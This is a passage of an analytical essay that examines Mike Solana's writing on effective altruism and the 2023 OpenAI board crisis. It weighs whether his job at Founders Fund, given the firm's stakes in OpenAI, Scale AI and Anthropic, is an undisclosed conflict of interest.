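The rhetoric is also hard to blame on doomers alone. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, said after the attack that doomers should look at what they had "helped incite". People replied that AI executives had been predicting disaster too. Altman wrote in 2015 that a superhuman machine might wipe people out while pursuing some other goal. In Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts*, a column about Altman's request for calmer language, Casey Newton asked who had inflamed the debate in the first place. Some of the violence had no obvious connection with fears of extinction. Days before the firebombing, someone fired 13 rounds at the home of an Indianapolis councilman who supported a local data centre, and left a note reading "No data centers".

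The attack is a reason for people who expect extinction to choose their words carefully and watch for dangerous followers, as Covarrubias urged. But it is not evidence of how likely extinction is, because a warning can be true even if it inspires a crime.

### The cult and the boardroom

Solana gives his fullest account of effective altruism in *OpenAI, the Complete Story*, which he wrote over Thanksgiving 2023, within days of Altman's return as chief executive. He says "a handful of decel cult members" hijacked the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI and tried to wreck the company to save the world from an imaginary demon.

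Besides the insults, Solana offers an explanation of how this happened. OpenAI's directors held no shares in the business, so they would lose no money if it collapsed. Three directors had left earlier in the year, and the rest could not agree on replacements. Without a financial incentive, Solana argues, people in a small, insular group seek status from one another, and in this group status depended on fearing AI. He calls Yudkowsky the group's pope and notes that two directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, sat on the boards of organizations linked to effective altruism. He also accuses directors of conflicts of interest.

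OpenAI's board had said that Sam Altman was "not consistently candid." Solana thought this was probably an invention, an exaggeration or a misunderstanding. He quoted a memo in which Brad Lightcap, an OpenAI executive, blamed a breakdown in communication and ruled out malfeasance. "In other words, Sam was a bad texter," Solana wrote. The board had explained itself so poorly that this was an understandable guess at the time, but it looks less plausible now.

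In a May 2024 interview on *The TED AI Show*, Toner said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman had not told the board he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and that he had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. She also said that two executives had come to the directors with complaints and screenshots. Toner had an obvious interest in defending her decision, so her word alone would be weak evidence.

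Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and another director, supported much of her account under oath in October 2025, in a deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. He had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors, accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He had considered removing Altman for at least a year. Much of his evidence came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and he admitted that he had relied on second-hand accounts and hadn't checked some of them. He also thought the board had rushed the process and lacked experience.

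In April 2026 The New Yorker published a long investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, which Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger and harsh critic of Altman, quoted at length in *OpenAI #16*. On a call after Altman's firing, the directors pressed him to admit a pattern of deception, and people on the call remembered him answering, "I can't change my personality." Altman said he didn't recall this. The reporters also found that he had spent hours briefing the board without mentioning that Microsoft had released an early version of ChatGPT in India before a required safety review. They wrote that the documents contained no single conclusive piece of evidence, only an accumulation of alleged deceptions that might each look minor. Dataconomy reported that Altman, in his reply to the article, admitted several mistakes and described himself as "conflict-averse".

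The official review partly supports both sides. OpenAI hired the law firm WilmerHale to conduct it and summarized the findings in March 2024. The firm concluded that the directors had acted within their authority after losing trust in Altman, but that his conduct did not require his removal. It criticized them for acting without a full inquiry and without giving him a chance to respond. It also found that concerns about product safety, the pace of development and the company's finances had not caused the decision. OpenAI did not publish a full report, and people who spoke to The New Yorker questioned how thorough the review had been.

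If WilmerHale was right about the cause, Solana's central claim that the directors fired Altman to stop a machine god is wrong. Fear of AI may still have played a part. Sutskever thought that Altman's behaviour made OpenAI a bad place to create safe artificial general intelligence, so that fear probably made some directors less willing to tolerate dishonesty. But Sutskever and Adam D'Angelo, whose votes the board needed, were not known as effective altruists, and the complaints came from OpenAI's own management. Solana's evidence that Yudkowsky had influence over the board was a post about the firing and a later denial. Solana called the denial suspicious, but by that reasoning nothing Yudkowsky said could have cleared him.

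Solana also portrays Toner as a fanatic, saying she told an executive that destroying the company would fulfil her mission. The New York Times had reported a milder remark, that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. This was a startling thing to say to people who were about to lose their jobs, but it was a defensible reading of OpenAI's charter, under which the organization's primary duty was to humanity.

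Some of Solana's account has held up. He expected Altman never to lose control of OpenAI again, and Altman still runs it. He also predicted that "off will come the AI safety wheels". OpenAI had promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on aligning superintelligent AI, but four people close to the team told The New Yorker that it received one or two percent. OpenAI dissolved the team in 2024. The company disputes that it kept its better chips for profitable work. Solana also wrote admiringly that Altman had gone "off to church" with the effective altruists and supported regulation to appease them. If that is true, the board had some reason to wonder whether Altman told people what they wanted to hear.

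Near the end of the essay, Solana also criticized his own side. Almost nobody, he complained, was asking who had designed such a strange company, or what Microsoft's control of a centralizing technology would mean for censorship and competition. "Our own cult, perhaps?" he wrote. This is the fairest passage in the essay, but it weakens the rest, because if groupthink affects Altman's admirers as much as his opponents, it can't show which of them is right about AI.

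### Scott Alexander's defence of effective altruism

No prominent effective altruist appears to have answered the essay by name. The best-known defence from that month is *In Continued Defense Of Effective Altruism*, which Scott Alexander published on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. It replies to a wide range of critics, from socialists to technology investors, and does not mention Solana.

Alexander argued that effective altruism had saved about 200,000 lives, mostly from malaria. He based this rounded estimate on two charities. One buys bed nets, largely with the movement's money, and claimed to have prevented 185,000 deaths. The other received about $100 million a year and could prevent a death for roughly $5,000, or 20,000 deaths a year. He put the current rate at around 50,000 lives saved a year, more than the United States would save by ending gun deaths, AIDS and melanoma and preventing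 a September 11-scale attack.

Alexander conceded that the movement had made mistakes, including its alliance with Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire who turned out to be a fraud, and its part in the OpenAI affair. He called these "comparatively minor" next to the lives it had saved. The people who lost money to Bankman-Fried might disagree, and Alexander acknowledged that the harm to them was real.

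The malaria figures correct Solana's picture of the movement. He says that fear of AI overtook its other causes, and his examples of its charity include research and a campaign to reduce the pain of shrimp, but not bed nets. The figures don't refute the charge that the movement is a doomsday cult, since a group can do a great deal of good and still be wrong about the end of the world. They are relevant to whether effective altruists are sincere, as is Alexander's guess that they have donated a few hundred kidneys to strangers. By Solana's own test of revealed preference, giving away a kidney should count as some evidence of sincerity.

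Alexander comes close to Solana on two points. He admits to "slightly conflating EA, rationalism, and AI doomerism" because separating them would be hard work. His list of the movement's accomplishments also includes, with some irony, that it "held majority control of OpenAI for one wild weekend".

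## Does his job at Founders Fund create a conflict of interest?

A conflict of interest is a financial or personal stake that could bias someone's judgement, whether or not it does. Solana has one by that definition. When he wrote about the fight over OpenAI in November 2023, his employer had a financial interest in the company, and he didn't tell his readers. It is less clear how much this should lower anyone's trust in his writing on AI, because some of his opinions run against the firm's interests and others are older than most of its AI investments.

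### What he does there and what the firm owns

Founders Fund lists Solana among its staff, separately from the partners. As chief marketing officer, he runs the firm's podcast, its annual summit and Hereticon, a conference for "thoughtcrime". The firm joked in its invitation to the October 2024 Hereticon that guests who weren't trying to destroy the world might not be trying hard enough. Partners in a venture firm usually take a share of the profits when an investment succeeds. Neither Solana nor the firm appears to have said whether he does, so it is unclear how much he personally stands to gain.

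Pirate Wires raised more money after its early funding from Founders Fund and Thiel. In *We Are the Media Now* (July 2024), Solana wrote that he had raised a round of financing 18 months earlier, around January 2023, but he did not name the investors.

Founders Fund agreed to buy its OpenAI shares from existing holders in the same month, at a $29 billion valuation, according to The Information's *Some OpenAI Investors Sit Out Share Sale*. It bought no more when OpenAI arranged another sale late that year at an $86 billion valuation, and it was largely avoiding generative AI companies at the time. According to Fortune (2025), it invested again in OpenAI's August 2025 round, when the company was worth about $300 billion.

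The firm's investment in Scale AI is older. Scale sells labelled data, examples that people have sorted or corrected for AI companies to train models on. Founders Fund led Scale's $100 million funding round in August 2019 and, according to Scale, invested again in May 2024. A year later, Meta bought 49 percent of Scale and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run Meta's AI work.

In February 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, announced that Founders Fund had co-led its $30 billion funding round at a $380 billion valuation (Anthropic, 2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Finalizes $30 Billion Funding at $380 Billion Value* (2026) also reported the firm's role. Founders Fund was one of five co-leads, under two lead investors, and Anthropic did not publish how much each firm invested. The same month, SpaceX, which Founders Fund had backed since 2008, acquired Elon Musk's AI company, xAI.

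A halt like the one Yudkowsky wants would badly hurt these investments. Anthropic's sales were running at $14 billion a year when it raised the money, so investors valued it at about 27 times annual sales. They were betting on growth, and Anthropic reported that sales had grown more than tenfold in each of the previous three years. If it could no longer train larger models, it could still sell the ones it had, but competitors would catch up and prices would fall. Scale would also lose business because its customers would need less training data.

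Milder regulation could help or hurt Founders Fund's investments. Safety tests and reporting rules cost money, but a large company can bear the cost more easily than a start-up, so the rules might protect OpenAI and Anthropic from newcomers. Anthropic endorsed one such law, California's SB 53, in September 2025. But a venture firm also makes money from newcomers. So the investments give Founders Fund a strong reason to oppose a moratorium and a much weaker one to oppose a bill like SB 1047, which Dean Ball attacked in Pirate Wires.

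### What journalists have objected to

Most of the criticism, including Christopher Beam's in The Atlantic, is about Pirate Wires in general. In July 2024, three months before Beam's profile, Zoë Bernard included the publication in a Business Insider article on media friendly to the tech industry, with a headline about tech elites "taking a page from Fox News". She quoted Trae Stephens, a Founders Fund partner, who called Pirate Wires "techno-optimistic" and compared reading it to being inside Solana's brain. Solana had rejected the "techno-optimistic" label a few weeks earlier, saying he merely valued technology and business and criticized both all the time.

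In September 2025 the journalist Radley Balko called Pirate Wires a "rich-people-backed platform". He had a quarrel with the site over an article about his writing on immigration.

These complaints don't address the AI essays. No prominent journalist appears to have discussed those essays alongside the firm's OpenAI shares, though the charge is strongest there because one can name the asset and the event that threatened it. By contrast, a publication's rich backers may not care what it prints about San Francisco politics.

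### Polymarket and Scale AI

Solana has shown that he can disclose conflicts of interest very well. In November 2024 he published a report that Kalshi, a company that runs markets for betting on events, was paying influencers to portray the head of its rival Polymarket, whose home the FBI had just raided, as a criminal. The report (Pirate Wires, 2024) opened with a long note in which Solana called himself "almost laughably conflicted". He disclosed that Polymarket bought advertising from Pirate Wires, that Founders Fund had invested in Polymarket, and that a Kalshi employee who featured in the story had recently interviewed for a job at Pirate Wires and then withdrawn. He also mentioned that he had once worked with Kalshi's chief executive on an article. He said the conflicts had at first made him not want to publish, and he asked readers to judge the piece with them in mind.

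CoinDesk's *Mudslinging Sullies Prediction Markets Just as Sector's Prospects Brighten* (2024) repeated both Polymarket ties and still treated the screenshots as damning. In December TechCrunch reported that Kalshi's chief executive had admitted on a podcast that his company enlisted influencers against Polymarket. So a writer with a serious conflict had published a true story that also helped one of his employer's investments, and readers had enough information to be suspicious and check it.

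*We Are the Media Now*, published four months earlier, is much less careful. It opens by defending Scale's Alexandr Wang, who had announced that the company would not consider race or sex in hiring. TechCrunch had published two critical articles about him, which Solana calls "hit jobs". He praises Wang for saying something obviously right and mocks the reporters at length. He never mentions that Founders Fund had invested in Scale, or that it had put in more money less than two months before the piece. Later he lists Peter Thiel among the "major players" whom Pirate Wires will always interview, without adding that he works for Thiel's firm.

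Solana would probably have taken Wang's side anyway, since he had been attacking diversity activists in technology companies for years. The omission is still odd, because he argues in the same essay that "the more we share our biases, the more our readers trust us".

### The two essays of 2023

Neither of Solana's polemics that year discloses his firm's financial interest in AI. In April, three months after Founders Fund agreed to buy shares in the company best known for large training runs, *Bomb the Data Centers (Smart People Agree)* attacked a proposal to end them. Yudkowsky's article in TIME explains the timing better than the share purchase does, and no government was about to adopt the proposal. A suspicious reader could still think the purchase influenced Solana, since only a little earlier, in *Chaos*, he had complained that the people building AI had no coherent plan. A sentence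 of disclosure would have been good practice, though I doubt it would have changed many readers' minds about airstrikes on data centers.

The November essay, *OpenAI, the Complete Story*, differs because the events it describes directly threatened the firm's money. At least 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees had said they would leave, and Microsoft had offered to take them. Solana wrote that Microsoft was negotiating to acquire perhaps the most important company in the world "for approximately $0". That would have left existing shareholders with very little. Altman's return prevented that loss, and Solana told the story as Altman's victory over religious fanatics.

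He also blamed the crisis partly on the directors' lack of shares in the company. Readers of that argument would want to know that his employer had a financial interest in OpenAI.

Solana also had doubts about Microsoft's power and his own side's groupthink, so his conclusions were not simply what an investor would want to hear. Founders Fund's caution about generative AI that winter makes it less likely that anyone there was pressing him, as its marketing chief, to promote OpenAI. But although the firm declined to buy more shares, it still had a financial interest in the ones it had already bought.

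### The standard he applied to Toner and McCauley

In the same essay, Solana accused three of the directors who removed Altman of having conflicts of their own. Adam D'Angelo's company, Quora, had a chatbot product that competed with OpenAI's. Solana wrote that Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley were "both wed to Open Philanthropy", a grant-making organization funded by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who had also invested in Anthropic.

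The links were real. Toner had worked for Open Philanthropy, and in 2023 she worked at a Georgetown University research centre that depended heavily on Open Philanthropy's grants. McCauley sat on the British board of Effective Ventures, another recipient. But each link runs from a director to an organization, then to its funder, and then to the funder's main donor, who owned the shares. Neither woman is known to have had any part in those shares. Solana acknowledged that the connection looked tenuous. Open Philanthropy had also given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, so the same chain of money led to both companies.

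Toner's own conduct gave Solana better evidence. In October 2023 she co-wrote a paper that compared Anthropic's decision to delay its chatbot favourably with OpenAI's release of ChatGPT, and Altman complained to her about it. Solana called the paper an attack on OpenAI by one of its own directors. He did not mention The Information's report that same week that the board had approached Anthropic about a merger. In his 2025 deposition, Ilya Sutskever recalled that the idea came up the day after the firing and that Toner had seemed the most supportive of it. The talks failed, and they don't show that she removed Altman for Anthropic's benefit, but a director with ties to people close to a competitor should expect questions about those ties.

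If those ties count as a conflict, so does Solana's, which is more direct because Founders Fund paid him a salary and had an interest in OpenAI, with no charity or donor in between.

A fair reply is that a director has more power than a columnist. Toner and McCauley could remove a chief executive and had a legal duty to the organization they governed, while Solana could only try to persuade people. It makes sense to ask directors with conflicts to step back from some decisions, and to ask a columnist only to disclose his conflicts to readers. Solana did not make that disclosure in his essay, which accused other people of hidden interests.

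### How he defends himself

Solana has been open about his job. Reason's 2022 interview *Mike Solana* introduced him as a vice president at Thiel's Founders Fund. Newcomer's *Silicon Valley's Media War*, an October 2025 episode that discussed Thiel's influence on the media, introduced him by both of his titles. He told The Atlantic that Pirate Wires is fully independent, and in the Kalshi note he says he works at Founders Fund "separately".

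Anyone who follows him therefore knows that a venture capital firm pays him, but they may not know which companies it has invested in. The firm's purchase of OpenAI shares had been in the news, but journalists put a disclosure in the article itself so that readers don't have to remember such news. The word "separately" also describes how his two jobs are organized, which doesn't address the concern that one man holds both.

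He relies more on the business model. Solana promises new readers that Pirate Wires will stay behind its paywall, because writing designed to earn advertising revenue "inevitably flattens to a single voice". The investor Joe Lonsdale, who co-founded Palantir with Thiel, interviewed Solana and summarized him as making a similar case for subscriptions (*Mike Solana on Exposing Government Corruption*, 2024). Subscriptions do help, because a publication with many paying readers can survive losing one backer and has less need of clickbait.

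But it matters who the subscribers are. In *We Are the Media Now*, Solana asks rich people in technology to buy 20 gift subscriptions each, invites the heads of famous companies to ask about team subscriptions, and urges them all to give their scoops to him rather than to hostile reporters. He promises to keep defending them when others malign them unfairly. Pirate Wires could end up sympathetic to technology companies without taking orders from an investor, because it also depends on them for sales and news. And it does sell advertising, as the Polymarket deal shows.

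Solana lists companies he has criticized, including Apple, for giving in to activist employees, and Google, over its Gemini model. The hostile coverage is real, but most of the companies on his list are giants, not the younger firms in which Founders Fund was investing.

His last defence is that everyone else is biased too. He says established newsrooms are full of people whose identity depends on opposing technology and business, and he thinks readers trust a writer who admits his leanings more than one who pretends to have none. In *newcomer + solana*, Newcomer calls him "an old foe" but says their live debate, which covered bias in the technology press, was disappointingly friendly.

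Solana has a point about money. The Atlantic signed a licensing deal with OpenAI in May 2024, five months before it published Beam's profile, and Business Insider's owner had signed one in December 2023. Google's NotebookLM, an AI product, sponsored the Newcomer episode. Solana makes his leanings clear in his writing, but that doesn't tell readers about a shareholding, and they need to know about both.

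### Thiel, Yudkowsky and Anthropic

Peter Thiel's history does not fit well with the simplest version of the charge, which is that an AI investor pays Solana to attack people who want to stop AI. From the mid-2000s Thiel was one of the main donors to Yudkowsky's institute, then called the Singularity Institute, and he gave it more than $1 million over about a decade. The founders of DeepMind, the British AI company, got to know him through the institute's annual conference in 2010, which led Founders Fund to become one of their first investors. Google bought DeepMind in 2014. So for several years Thiel was funding both warnings about advanced AI and its development.

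Thiel has since turned against Yudkowsky. The Washington Post reported from recordings that, in private lectures in San Francisco in 2025, he named Yudkowsky and the climate activist Greta Thunberg as the kind of people who might serve as a modern Antichrist by frightening the world into stopping science. According to the journalist Keach Hagey, he had also warned Altman over dinner in November 2023 that Yudkowsky had "programmed" half the people at OpenAI. The board fired Altman soon afterwards, and within days Solana published much the same explanation for the firing.

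That resemblance may matter more than the shares. It doesn't show that Thiel told Solana what to write. People who have worked together for years tend to share friends and theories, and Solana was mocking fear of AI in 2018, before the firm had bought into Scale, OpenAI or Anthropic. But an employee who agrees with his boss about who the enemy is has less reason to test the idea, and readers would not have learned that from a disclosure about OpenAI.

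The Anthropic investment now gives Solana the opposite incentive. In 2023 he treated a connection to Anthropic as a sign that OpenAI's directors were compromised, and he tied the company to effective altruism through Moskovitz. His employer has since helped lead one of Anthropic's largest funding rounds. Anthropic also employs people who warn of extinction, such as Evan Hubinger. If Solana wrote only to protect the firm's investments, he would have a reason to be gentler with the movement that shaped the company. But in the autumn of 2026 he was still mocking people who fear extinction. Pirate Wires has also advertised for a reporter to investigate how effective altruism and AI safety influence the big AI companies, and honest reporting on that subject could easily embarrass Anthropic.
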